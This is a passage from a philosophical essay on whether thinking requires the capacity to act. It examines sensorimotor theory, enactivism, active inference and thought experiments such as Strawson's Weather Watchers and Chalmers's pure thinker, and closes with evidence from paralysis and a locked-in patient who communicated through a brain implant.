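But the same receptors would also keep responding if the eye stayed still and the line slid along its own length. Prinz makes this objection about shapes in general, since a person who doesn't move can learn what an object looks like from several angles by watching it turn. O'Regan and Noë themselves describe visual shape in terms of the distortions that occur when an object moves relative to us or we move relative to it. They could reply that a viewer who had never moved couldn't tell these cases apart, but they would need a further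 argument to show that such a viewer couldn't see shapes at all.

In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë wrote that "to perceive you must be in possession of sensorimotor bodily skill". This implies that a being that has never had such skill has never seen anything. People who keep still needn't stop seeing, though, because they can have a skill without using it.

The philosopher Ned Block, who reviewed the book in 2005, objected that Noë had mistaken causes of experience for parts of it. Movement certainly affects what we experience, and practice at moving may affect it too, but it doesn't follow that either is part of the experience. Block thought that a brain in the right state is enough for the experience, without the rest of the body. Prinz compares vision with a motion-sensitive lamp, whose light depends on movement but doesn't consist of it.

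O'Regan answered Block in a joint article (O'Regan and Block, 2012). On O'Regan's account, part of what makes an experience visual is that our brains are tuned to certain facts, such as that closing our eyes would stop the stimulation. If this tuning is a state of the brain, Block can be right that the brain is enough for visual experience even if O'Regan is right that the brain must be tuned this way. They would then disagree about whether this tuning makes the experience visual or merely accompanies it.

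O'Regan and Noë's best argument for the stronger answer is that it can begin to explain why seeing feels different from hearing, by pointing to differences in how stimulation changes with movement. If seeing is just activity in a certain brain area, they say, we have no idea why that activity should feel different from hearing. Their argument won't persuade someone who doubts that any pattern of expectations could explain how red looks.

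In *Visual experience and motor action* (2001), Clark also questioned the assumption that what we consciously see directly controls our fine movements. He thought that conscious seeing has more to do with reasoning and choosing what to do. When Ana picks out the milk from among the juice cartons, her choice depends on what she consciously sees, but how wide she opens her fingers may depend on visual processing she isn't aware of. In *Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (2001), Clark and Toribio doubted that every difference in sensorimotor contingencies makes a difference to experience. If Ana's eyes move slightly more slowly because their muscles are tired, the milk needn't look any different.

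So when Clark wrote about the pure reflector, he already thought that experience bears on action through choices and plans. This view suits a theory of concepts better than a view about finger movements would. It also loosens the connection between experience and action, because a plan can be carried out later. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2001) made the related point that vision is also for finding out about the world, and that what we find out can change our beliefs and lead to further inferences. For example, Ana may notice the milk while looking for the butter and not use that fact until Thursday.

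Even if sensorimotor theory is right about seeing, it needs an extra step to explain her thought at the desk. O'Regan and Noë say that the outside world is its own representation, because we can always look again. That helps less when she is thinking about milk behind a closed door in another room, and it doesn't help at all when she is thinking about dinosaurs, because she can't look at them.

### Living things and what matters to them

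Noë calls his theory enactive, but the word "enactivism" also refers to a broader approach that begins with life. Its best-known statements are *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007).

The basic example is a single cell. It takes in nutrients and uses them to build its membrane, which holds the ingredients together so that the building can continue. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, a cell must constantly remake itself or it falls apart.

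A cell can fail to keep itself alive, so things around it can be good or bad for it. Bacteria, for example, swim towards sugar, which they need. The sugar would have the same chemical structure without bacteria, but it wouldn't be food. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for responding to things according to what they mean for one's own survival, and regard it as the simplest form of cognition. If every mind needs sense-making, and sense-making needs an organism that regulates its dealings with its surroundings, then nothing without such dealings has a mind.

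This resembles claim (d), except that enactivists count more than overt movement as "activity". A person who can't move still digests food and fights infections. If processes like these are enough, enactivism implies that she must be alive to think, but it implies little about whether she must be able to move. If only movement counts, people who become unable to move are as much a problem for enactivism as for (d).

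It is also hard to explain how things mattering to an organism could lead to thoughts that can be true or false. Sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not the bacterium represents it, and there may be milk in the fridge even if this matters to nobody. Many enactivists avoid the problem by denying that cognition consists in handling representations. *Ambivalent Tolman* gives Gallagher's account of how we understand other people as an example. On the traditional view, Ana uses a theory about minds to work out what her guest wants. Gallagher thinks she can see it directly in his movements and the situation, as he reaches towards the fridge with a cup in his other hand. This is plausible while the guest is in the kitchen, but if she wonders what he wanted yesterday, she can no longer see what he was doing.

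### Minds without content

Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, accept that some thinking involves content but deny that what they call basic minds have any. They think that most of what people and other animals do is skilled interaction with their surroundings, which we can explain without content. In their view, only minds that have taken part in a culture have content.

Hutto and Myin's argument starts from philosophers' attempts to explain content in terms of natural relations. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so somebody can use the rings to work out the age, but the rings aren't true or false. Hutto and Myin conclude that a reliable connection, even a lawful one, doesn't amount to content. Teleosemantics adds biological function, so that a frog's visual state has the function of helping the frog catch flies. They accept that this explains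 how the frog can be directed at flies and how this can go wrong. But a heart can also fail to perform its function without misrepresenting anything. On their view, the frog has intentionality because its snapping is directed at flies, but nothing inside it has truth conditions. They defend the same combination of intentionality without content for conscious experience.

This would count against Fodor's view that, to be about cows, a symbol mainly needs a reliable causal connection to them. He also held that thought with content comes before language, whereas Hutto and Myin hold that it depends on social practices that include language.

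Hutto and Myin's account is equally damaging to Prinz and Clark's. Suppose a crow can find eggs, recognise them, carry them without breaking them and hide them from other crows. Prinz and Clark hold that abilities of this kind make up the concept EGG. Hutto and Myin can agree that the crow has a mind, and that its mind consists largely in such abilities, but they would deny that these abilities give it a thought that could be true or false. On their view, the crow would also have to take part in practices of making claims and accepting correction, and skill with eggs cannot substitute for that.

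Prinz and Clark might reply that making a claim is also an action. But then very few kinds of action would contribute to content. Ana's trips to the fridge would be irrelevant, and only her saying that there is milk, and taking it back when her brother shows her the empty carton, would count. That is a theory about conversation, which is very different from the idea that brains are for controlling bodies.

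Noë argues that Hutto and Myin have sidestepped the problem of intentionality, and accuses them of eliminativism, or getting rid of what they were supposed to explain. Their account also has difficulty explaining how the practices began. To correct Ana, her brother must notice that the carton is empty, understand what she has claimed and see that the two conflict. Each of these seems to require thoughts with content, just as the chess players who agree to use a bottle cap as a pawn must already have the concept of a pawn. Hutto and Myin could reply that people trained each other to respond in certain ways before anyone understood the responses as claims, as small children learn to take turns before they grasp that there is a rule.

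In their later book *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin explain perceiving, imagining and remembering as interactions between contentless activity and thinking that involves content. This makes their view easier to apply to adults, but they must then say where one ends and the other begins. Ana's memory of pouring milk seems to be both, since it guides her hand and could be mistaken.

### Changing the prediction or changing the world

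Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Clark drew on it in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), which presents the brain as constantly predicting what its senses will pick up. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) explains that when a prediction turns out wrong, a creature can change the prediction or change its surroundings so that the prediction comes true.

Active inference relies on a double meaning of "expect". A teacher who expects the class to be quiet may be forecasting silence or demanding it. In active inference, one state is both forecast and demand, much like Clark's action-oriented representations. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes action as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an agent predicts the state it will be in and then acts to bring it about.

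The quantity that both methods reduce is *variational free energy*. Let *s* be a sensation, *h* the hidden state of the world behind it, and *q* the creature's current belief about *h*. Then:

F = D[*q*(*h*), *p*(*h* given *s*)] − ln *p*(*s*)

D measures how far the creature's belief is from the one it should have after the sensation, given its own model and the rules of probability. D is zero if the two beliefs are the same and positive otherwise. The other part, −ln *p*(*s*), is called *surprisal*. The less probable a sensation is under the model, the greater its surprisal.

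Suppose that before Ana picks up a carton, her model assigns a 90% probability to its being full and 10% to its being empty. Full cartons feel heavy, and empty ones feel light, 90% of the time. She picks up the carton and it feels light. Her model gave this only an 18% probability, and she should now think the carton is equally likely to be full or empty.

| What Ana does | D | Surprisal | Free energy |
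|---|---|---|---|
| Feels a light carton and keeps her old belief | 0.37 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| Feels a light carton and revises her belief | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Swaps it for one that feels heavy, and revises her belief | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ana can bring free energy down to 1.71 by changing her mind, but no further, because the carton still feels light. To reduce the surprisal itself, she has to get a different sensation, which she can do by swapping the carton. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) makes the same point in general terms and applies it to an organism that needs to stay at a certain temperature. If the organism only revised its beliefs, it could estimate accurately how cold it was but still die of cold.

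Living things therefore have to act to stay in the conditions they need, which explains why evolution would produce brains that guide action. This doesn't show that a being has to act to make inferences, and the mathematics suggests that it doesn't. *A New Approach for Knowledge Generation Using Active Inference* (2025) notes that removing action leaves ordinary Bayesian inference, the revision of beliefs in light of evidence.

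*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explicitly covers the inactive case. It uses "particle" for anything with internal states and a boundary that separates them from the outside. The boundary always includes sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and may include active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A particle without active states is *inert*, but its internal states can still behave like a Bayesian filter, a standard method for estimating something that changes over time from noisy measurements. The equations allow for inert particles, which are the nearest thing in this framework to a pure reflector.

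Friston and his co-authors add that we could never observe whether an inert particle was doing this, and give the interior of a black hole as an example. They infer that claims about what such things are or know can concern only active particles. But our inability to observe an inert particle doing this is only a limit on our evidence, as it was with the egg-boiling lodger who never reacts to anything.

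The framework is also very general. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempted a theory of every "thing" that we can distinguish statistically from other things, and said that it lets us *interpret* a thing's internal states as representing what is outside it. If we can interpret even very simple systems this way, the interpretation can't by itself explain what makes Ana's thought a thought about milk. Friston and colleagues distinguish a class of "strange" particles, whose active states affect their internal states only through the senses. Such a particle has to infer its own actions from their results, so it looks more like an agent.

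Active inference differs, however, from the older picture in which perception is complete before action begins. Engineers often design the part of a machine that estimates its situation separately from the part that controls it. *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory and active inference* (2018) argues that active inference drops one of the requirements for this separation, and so agrees with at least some embodied theories that perception and action are deeply entangled. This is a claim about how creatures that act are built, so it does not change the case of the inert particle.

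### When is a cause also a part?

Block's complaint about sensorimotor theory closely resembles an objection to the *extended mind*. Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a forgetful person's memory if he relies on it as other people rely on their brains. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, accused Clark of a coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it interacts closely with one. They joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil could think that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician.

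They also proposed that a process is cognitive only if it involves *non-derived* content, meaning content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpreting or using a thing in a certain way. The word "milk" in a notebook has derived content, because it is about milk only thanks to people who read and write English. Ana's thought presumably has non-derived content, since nobody has to interpret it.

Clark's 2006 reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, quotes the pencil joke and answers that nobody claimed the pencil thinks. *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) reproduces a passage in which he finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether an object is "cognitive" on its own. A single neuron doesn't think that two and two make four either, yet neurons are parts of people who do. But Adams and Aizawa had already complained that Clark gave little more than a hint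 about what distinguishes the cognitive from the noncognitive. Without that distinction, it is hard to say whether a person with a pencil counts as a cognitive system, as a person with a neuron does, and if not, why not.

The philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman doubted that the distinction between coupling and constitution deserves so much weight, because researchers in mature sciences such as physics and economics get by without asking what constitutes what. An economist may include a country's trading partners in a model or leave them out, depending on what she wants to explain. But if Ross and Ladyman are right, they undermine Prinz and Clark's claim as well as the critics' objection to it, since Prinz and Clark were also saying what content constitutively depends on. Aizawa (2012) replied to the general impatience with the distinction in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*,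 arguing that most people now recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but that such arguments remain more common in the literature than supporters of extended cognition realise.

The charge is strongest against anyone who infers "movement is part of perception" directly from "movement affects perception". It is weaker against claim (c), which doesn't make Ana's walk to the fridge part of her thinking. Something can help determine what a thought is about without being part of the thinker or the thinking. On Fodor's own theory, for example, COW is about cows because of how it is connected with them, and no one thinks this makes cows part of Ana's thinking. Prinz and Clark can say the same about fetching, pouring and drinking. They can't base their argument on Adams and Aizawa's test, though, because the test presupposes that some states have non-derived content and doesn't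 settle whether action helps to provide it.

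## Could there be a thinker that never acts?

Philosophers had imagined inactive minds long before Prinz and Clark described the pure reflector. Some of these imaginary beings only hide what they feel, while others can't move or can't sense anything. The difference matters because a being that shows no behaviour may still be disposed to behave, and only a being with no such disposition tests the claim that thoughts get their content from the actions they can support.

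### Pain without wincing

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used imaginary beings to attack behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior* (1963). Schlosser explains in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that philosophical behaviourists hold that being in pain is nothing more than wincing, moaning and trying to make the pain stop, or being disposed to do these things.

Putnam imagined a community of super-Spartans, whose adults have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They feel pain as we do and dislike it as much, and they may mention it in a calm, pleasant voice. Their children still cry, so a behaviourist could say that the children provide the connection between pain and crying. Putnam then imagined a later generation born already speaking the language and convinced that one mustn't show pain. Finally, he described the X-worlders, who have given up even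 talking about pain and will pretend not to know what the word means, even with a broken leg.

A behaviourist might reply that the X-worlder is still disposed to wince, but that his desire to hide the pain prevents it. Dispositions do interfere with each other in this way. In Schlosser's example, someone disposed to fall asleep when tired stays awake because of too much coffee. But this reply explains pain by mentioning a desire, and any explanation of the desire must mention beliefs and other mental states, so the behaviourist never explains pain purely in terms of behaviour. Schlosser thinks behaviourists can escape this circle by describing all the internal states together, each by its causes and effects, without using mental words. Each state would then be the basis of a disposition to behave, as the molecular structure of a glass is the basis of its fragility.

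X-worlders aren't much of a problem for Prinz and Clark's view. An X-worlder lacks only the behaviour that would show his pain. He still farms, cooks and keeps his hand off the stove, and he keeps a straight face because he knows he is in pain. To test the view, we need a being whose thoughts don't support any action at all.

### Rooted to the spot

Galen Strawson described thinkers that never act in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They see, think, feel and want, but they cannot move and aren't disposed to behave in any way. Atheist Ethicist's *thought experiments on desire* (2018) retells the example with plants that want sunshine and light rain and dislike heavy rain and dark clouds.

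Suppose a Weather Watcher sees a dark cloud, judges that it will rain by evening and hopes that it won't. It can't take shelter, warn its neighbours or even sigh. If Strawson's description makes sense, the Weather Watcher's thought is about rain, but not because of anything the Weather Watcher can do.

Strawson's target was a family of theories that define mental states partly by the behaviour they produce. Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, defends one of them, functionalism, which identifies mental states by their dispositional connections with perceptions, actions and other mental states. He quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and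 one's other beliefs were true. On these definitions, the Weather Watchers have neither beliefs nor desires.

The definition of desire is also hard to apply to people. Suppose Ana wants it to be sunny on Saturday and believes that nothing she does will affect the weather. If her beliefs are true, none of her actions would tend to make Saturday sunny, so it is unclear what disposition her desire could consist in.

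Functionalists could respond by dropping the requirement that every mental state be connected with action. A Weather Watcher's belief that it will rain still has causes, such as the sight of the cloud, and effects, such as gloom and the thought that the ground will be wet tomorrow. Owens (2014) defends a dispositional theory of this broader kind, on which having a mental state is being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. But including dispositions to think and feel alongside dispositions to act does not show that they are enough on their own.

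### Can a Weather Watcher want anything?

Wanting is the hardest part of Strawson's story to accept, since it seems more closely tied to action than believing is. But another imaginary character, Radioman, is disposed to turn on radios without valuing doing so or anything that comes of it. We would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. If he doesn't, a disposition to act isn't enough for a desire. Nor is it necessary, if the Weather Watchers do want sunshine.

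Strawson held that a Weather Watcher's attitude to sunshine can be a desire because desire is more closely related to pleasure and displeasure than to action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with him about action and gives his own example of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. Anything she did to bring the apology about would prevent her from getting what she wants.

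Roughley doesn't think pleasure is essential to wanting either. Jock wants to take cold showers because he thinks they will keep him healthy, and he needn't expect to enjoy them. An office cleaner who wants to empty a bin isn't looking forward to it. People also want their children to do well after they themselves have died, when they won't be there to be pleased. Roughley accuses Strawson of generalising from our own case, a mistake Strawson had warned against. If there could be beings that want things without ever being moved to act, there could presumably also be beings that want things without ever feeling pleasure.

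He calls these beings the Disaffected Weather Watchers. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they no longer feel anything about it. Roughley thinks the core of wanting is an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that the sun shines", an idea he takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. In his view, the only other capacity a being needs in order to want is the capacity to believe, because a standard for how things should be requires some grasp of how they are.

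It is hard to see what would make this attitude a want. A meteorologist can sort days into sunny and cloudy without preferring either, and a Disaffected Weather Watcher seems to do the same. If its attitude is "let it be sunny" rather than "is it sunny?", something about the creature should make that description the right one. Ana's actions would do this for her, and pleasure would do it for Strawson's original Weather Watchers. Roughley lists other typical effects of wanting, such as noticing relevant information and daydreaming, but he allows us to remove those too. If we remove them all, "wanting" looks like a label that the storyteller has attached. So Strawson's version is easier to defend than Roughley's.

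*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) supports Strawson with examples of ordinary people. We can want to fly like a bird, want the past to have been different, or want something to happen on a distant planet. To answer a critic who might call these idle fancies and not real desires, Milligan describes a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance detected on another planet, is water. The man has no interest in Torter, but he badly wants his friend to be right, so he wants Torter to be water. He can do nothing to make it so, and he may not even feel frustrated about it.

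The critic could insist that the man is disposed to act, since he would do something if he came to believe it would help. Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to come by. Gandhi might have attempted murder if he had come to believe it was desirable, but it doesn't follow that he was disposed to murder. Milligan therefore proposes that the circumstances that trigger a disposition can't include changes in the person's beliefs about what is desirable or which actions would help. Someone who would act only after such a change has at most a disposition to *acquire* a disposition to act. Milligan notes that some of Strawson's commentators have treated this distinction as a quibble, citing Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998).

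Milligan's rule about which actions would help seems too strict. Suppose Ana wants milk and doesn't know that a shop has opened round the corner. She will go there as soon as someone tells her about it. It seems natural to say that she was ready all along to get milk by any convenient means, and then simply learned of one. But on Milligan's rule, she wasn't disposed to go to the shop until she heard about it.

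Even if Milligan is right about Torter, the man in his example acts on many other desires, and he may be able to want Torter to be water only because he can think about water, planets and friends in more practical ways. The example shows at most that an agent can have a particular desire without any matching disposition, whereas the Weather Watchers would have to have desires without being agents at all.

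### From the floating man to the pure thinker

Unlike Weather Watchers, who can see the weather, Chalmers's pure thinkers have never been able to sense anything, and they also lack quasi-sensory capacities such as visual imagery. He traces the idea to the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina), who imagined a man created all at once and fully grown. The man floats in the air with his eyes covered. No breeze touches him, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch each other. Avicenna thought this man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs or that anything outside him existed.

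Avicenna's story of the floating man is often read as an argument that the self is distinct from the body. It can also be used to argue that thinking doesn't require sensing, though it isn't quite strong enough to show this. As Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may feel the position of his limbs. He is an even weaker example of a being that can't act, because nothing in the story prevents him from moving his arms.

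Chalmers therefore imagines a being that never had any senses. His target is the thesis that, necessarily, anything that thinks has at some time been able to sense. He defines sensing generously, so that it includes awareness of one's own body, and says that we could restate the thesis in terms of *sensorimotor* capacities without weakening his case. If so, his argument also applies to the claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to act. It runs roughly as follows:

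1. We can conceive of a being that has never had any sensory or motor capacities, but that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something, at least on the face of it, then it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to think that we haven't really conceived of it or that it is impossible all the same.
3. There is no good defeater in this case.
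4. So such a being is possible.

This doesn't mean a human being could be like that. Chalmers thinks a person born without any working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. For similar reasons, a child might have to act in order to learn to think, and this wouldn't conflict with his argument.

Chalmers thinks the most important kind of defeater would be a hidden essence of thinking. Scientists might discover that all thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. A being without senses might then seem to think while really doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is tied so closely to how humans think, and says a being that schminks would be on a par with one that thinks. He then considers five claims that might supply a defeater.

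| Claim | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|
| All concepts consist partly of sensory representations | This is plausible for RED but much less so for TWO, and even Barsalou allows that artificial systems might have concepts of another kind |
| All thought depends partly on relations to the thinker's environment | Putnam and the philosopher Tyler Burge made this plausible for concepts such as WATER, and for people who rely on others to settle what a word means, but not for a solitary thinker's thought that two plus two is four |
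| All thinking depends partly on active use of tools | His own argument with Clark for the extended mind assumes that some thinking doesn't |
| All thinking depends partly on processes involving the body | Recent reviews of the evidence favour a weaker claim about some thinking |
| All thinking depends partly on processes involving motor action | The evidence again favours the weaker claim, and arithmetic may require mental action but hardly the capacity for bodily action |

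His answer about motor action matters most here, but it is very brief. The reviews he cites concern embodied cognition, including how far human concepts rely on the brain's sensory and motor systems, and they mostly provide evidence about the vehicles of thought. Prinz and Clark could accept that a mathematician's motor system plays no part when she thinks about primes, and still say that her thought gets its content from what she could use it to do.

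Chalmers's list also leaves out success semantics and teleosemantics, the theories most likely to support Prinz and Clark. He says he isn't offering a theory of content, though he finds it natural to suppose that concepts such as TWO and AND get their contents largely from their role in the thinker's own psychology. Many people who reject Prinz and Clark's view would agree, but they already believe that content doesn't depend on action.

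### What a pure thinker couldn't think

In a passage Chalmers quotes, Catherine Wilson says that minds that survived the death of the body would be "numb and inert", with no colours or sounds and no memories of their past lives. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker wouldn't be much fun, but he thinks a pure thinker could have many thoughts. It could think about arithmetic, and it could also think that it exists, that there are other thinkers, and that something causes its thoughts. If it could introspect, it might even develop a small science to explain patterns in its own thinking.

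He also admits considerable limits:

- It couldn't fully grasp RED, LOUD or PAINFUL.
- It would arguably lack a full grasp of WALKING, DANCING and SINGING, and wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle, though it might have a theoretical understanding of bodily action.
- It couldn't think of a thing it was perceiving as *this* or *that*, because it wouldn't perceive anything.
- It could think of space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as we experience it.
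- It would arguably lack concepts such as WATER and BARACK OBAMA, which require a connection with the things themselves. At best it could think of whatever fits a certain abstract description.

MILK presumably belongs with WATER on this list, so a pure thinker couldn't think, as Ana does, that there is milk in the fridge. But we can't attribute that to its inability to act, because it also lacks the senses that might have connected it with milk. Fodor would have as much trouble as Prinz and Clark explaining how a pure thinker could think about milk, because nothing outside the thinker triggers its symbols.

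The Weather Watchers are a better test because they have senses but can't act. Rain reliably causes a certain state in them, so on Fodor's theory they can think about rain. The concept of walking is harder. A Weather Watcher could recognise walking after watching animals go by, and could correctly think that one had walked away. Ana also knows from experience what walking is like and how to do it. Fodor and the pragmatists have long disagreed about whether this gives her a different concept or just more knowledge about the same thing.

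### A vat that works like a body

Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson argue that philosophers too easily imagine minds without bodies. In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), they consider the familiar story of a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat, and ask what the vat would have to do. It would have to supply the brain with oxygen and nutrients, remove waste, and keep adjusting the supply to the brain's activity. The brain is also constantly active without outside stimulation, and the brain and the rest of the body regulate each other, for example through hormones, so the vat would have to do the body's part. When the brain sent a command to turn the eyes, the signals coming back would have to change as they do when the eyes really turn.

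Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a vat capable of all this would be a substitute body. The brain inside it would still be embodied, though in an unusual way. They were writing about consciousness, but the same point applies to thought. Anyone who says that an isolated human brain could think about milk should explain what keeps that brain working.

Their argument is less helpful to someone who believes a brain has to act in order to think. If the brain's commands change what the vat's computer sends back, the brain is affecting its surroundings, although it is badly mistaken about what they are. It is then arguably an agent, so the story isn't about an inactive thinker. To make the brain inactive, we could disconnect its outgoing signals but keep its blood supply and incoming signals. Whether a human brain would go on thinking in that condition is a question for neuroscientists, and we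 can't infer the answer from the difficulty of building the vat.

A brain may also need things that are not part of thinking itself. Human brains may need something like a body to keep working, while Weather Watchers, with their different physiology, may need something else.

### Blocked dispositions and absent ones

A wine glass in a padded box and a steel cup will both survive a fall, but only the glass is fragile. Philosophers say that the padding *masks* its fragility.

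Paralysis is like the box. Milligan says that a paralysed person is still an agent, though an incapacitated one, and that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that don't lead to actions. If Ana became completely paralysed, she would still be ready to go to the fridge, in the sense that she would go if the paralysis lifted and she wanted milk.

| Being | Does it act? | Is it disposed to act? | Can it sense? |
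|---|---|---|---|
| X-worlder | Yes, but without showing pain | Yes | Yes |
| Floating man | Not as described | Yes, presumably | Yes, though he senses little or nothing at the moment |
| Completely paralysed person | No | Yes, but the paralysis blocks it | Usually |
| Weather Watcher | No | No | Yes |
| Pure thinker | No | No | No |

A thinker that never acts need not be a problem for Prinz and Clark. They say that the contents of thoughts depend on the actions those thoughts can support, and a disposition to act can connect a thought with an action even if it is blocked for a lifetime. Someone paralysed from the start, for example, might have dispositions to act that never show in behaviour, though whether a human being could acquire such dispositions without ever moving is a separate question.

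Defenders of embodied accounts must rule out a being with no dispositions to act, and how firmly depends on whether they think content always needs some contribution from action. If they think it does, they have to say that Weather Watchers are impossible, or that whatever goes on inside them isn't thought. If they think it doesn't, they can allow that Weather Watchers think about rain, but they then need to explain what gives those thoughts their content and why the same thing isn't enough in Ana's case.

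It isn't always obvious whether a disposition is blocked or absent. Suppose a surgeon gives a Weather Watcher an arm and an umbrella. If it puts the umbrella up at the next sign of rain, without having to learn anything, we might decide that it was already disposed to take shelter and lacked only the equipment. Milligan reports that Strawson proposed a rule for such cases, according to which the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals found in a human body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would do so if someone assembled it into an opera lover.

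The rule is sensible for a heap of chemicals, but we can't use it to decide whether the arm made the Weather Watcher an agent or only allowed an existing agent to act. If the creature already had machinery that could turn a wish to stay dry into a command to an arm, it had a disposition to act that was blocked. To make it a true counterexample, Strawson has to leave out that machinery too, so that its wishes lead only to other thoughts and feelings. The same distinction between a blocked disposition and a missing one applies to the egg-boiling lodger, whose supposed thoughts never affect what he does.

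### What can we learn from imagining such a being?

It is easy to imagine being a Weather Watcher by using one's own thoughts. Most people will probably picture a dark cloud, hear the words "here comes the rain" in their heads, and imagine being unable to move. Whatever gives thoughts content, these thoughts got theirs in lives full of action. If people instead imagine the creature from outside, they picture a stalk with complicated activity inside it. Nothing in that picture makes the activity about rain, and they know that it is about rain only because Strawson says so.

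One of Strawson's own examples fits different views of content, depending on the theory one starts with. He asks us to imagine a man in a dreamless sleep, who still counts as liking black olives. Someone then removes his brain and connects it to a machine that turns its activity into patterns of light. Strawson suggests that this activity is no more about olives than about patterns of light, because in itself, without experience, it isn't about anything. He offers this as an intuition rather than a proof. Prinz and Clark could use the same example to argue that the activity is about olives only when it is connected to a body that can find and eat them.

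The strength of the Weather Watchers example also depends on what kind of theory it is used against. If someone claims that "a thought about rain" *means* a state that would help its owner act successfully when it rains, then our ability to follow Strawson's story without sensing a contradiction is good evidence against the claim. But if the claim is a scientific hypothesis about what content turns out to be, the story is much weaker evidence, as Millikan and Neander argued about Swampman. Chalmers allows for this when he discusses hidden essences, so his conceivability argument works only if no theory that ties content to action is true.

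For Millikan, whether the Weather Watchers think about rain would depend on their history. Suppose two species are now exactly alike, but the ancestors of one could crawl, while the ancestors of the other never moved. The crawlers' thoughts about rain survived because those thoughts got them under rocks in time. On Millikan's account, their descendants may have inherited thoughts about rain, even though they can no longer do anything about it. The other species' inner states would need to have been useful in some other way, and it is hard to think of one if those states have never affected anything except each other.

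An inner state without content can't be true or false. A sequence of such states might correspond step by step to a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but it wouldn't prove anything to the being that went through it. So it doesn't help to say, as Chalmers does, that a being without real thoughts might have something just as good, which he calls schminking. Chalmers could reply that only states with content count as schminking, but that reply depends on whether a pure thinker's states have content, which is what the two sides disagree about.

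Prinz and Clark can't win the argument by assuming their own theory either. Strawson's story seems coherent to many readers, and success semantics and teleosemantics both have serious unsolved problems. It would be reasonable to deny that the Weather Watchers are possible if the denial followed from a theory that explained the thoughts of people and other animals much better than its rivals do, but odd otherwise.

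## What do experiments and patients show about thought without movement?

Weather Watchers are imaginary, but many real people have lost the power to move, and some were born without part of it. If someone who can no longer act goes on thinking, then claim (d), that nothing that cannot act can think, is false as it stands. Such a case doesn't test the more careful version of (d), which is about beings that have *never* been able to act. Children who have moved very little test (b), that a child must act in order to learn to think. Claim (c), that the actions a thought can support help to give it its content, is the hardest to test, because it isn't obvious what experimental result would count for or against it.

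### Losing the power to move

In the 1940s some doctors believed that curare, a South American arrow poison that relaxes muscles, also dulled the mind. The anaesthetist Scott Smith had his colleagues give him a purified form of it while he was awake. The experiment took place on 10 January 1946, according to *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an episode of the Curious Clinicians podcast. Smith became completely paralysed and couldn't breathe for himself. When he could speak again, he said that he had been fully conscious throughout, and he could describe what had happened around him. The team published the result in 1947.

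This evidence comes from one man, who was paralysed briefly and relied on his memory afterwards, but it is enough to refute the crude version of (d). It doesn't weaken (c), because Smith still had dispositions to act. Curare blocks the signals that pass from nerves to muscles, so his brain could still send commands that his body didn't carry out.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) paralyses people for much longer, because it destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Some patients on ventilators can still communicate with their eyes. When they lose that too, doctors call them completely locked in. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, describe a man in this condition who had electrodes implanted in two areas of his brain that normally help to control movement. They first asked him to attempt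 or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, and found no consistent signal. After nearly three months they tried something else:

1. A computer measured how fast a few of his brain cells were firing and played a tone, which rose as they fired faster.
2. He practised matching the tone to a high or a low target.
3. A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters, and afterwards single letters.
4. He held the tone high for "yes" or low for "no", usually for half a second.

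He began to spell freely on day 106 after the operation. He tried the speller on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Much of it was about his care, such as how high his head should be. He also ordered goulash soup, asked for an album by the band Tool, suggested a way to save whole phrases, and said he hoped to join a barbecue the next day. So he was thinking about things outside the room and events that hadn't happened yet.

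The evidence comes from one patient, whose performance varied a good deal from day to day. *PLOS Biology* had retracted an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, on communicating with such patients without an implant, so a replication by another group would be especially welcome.

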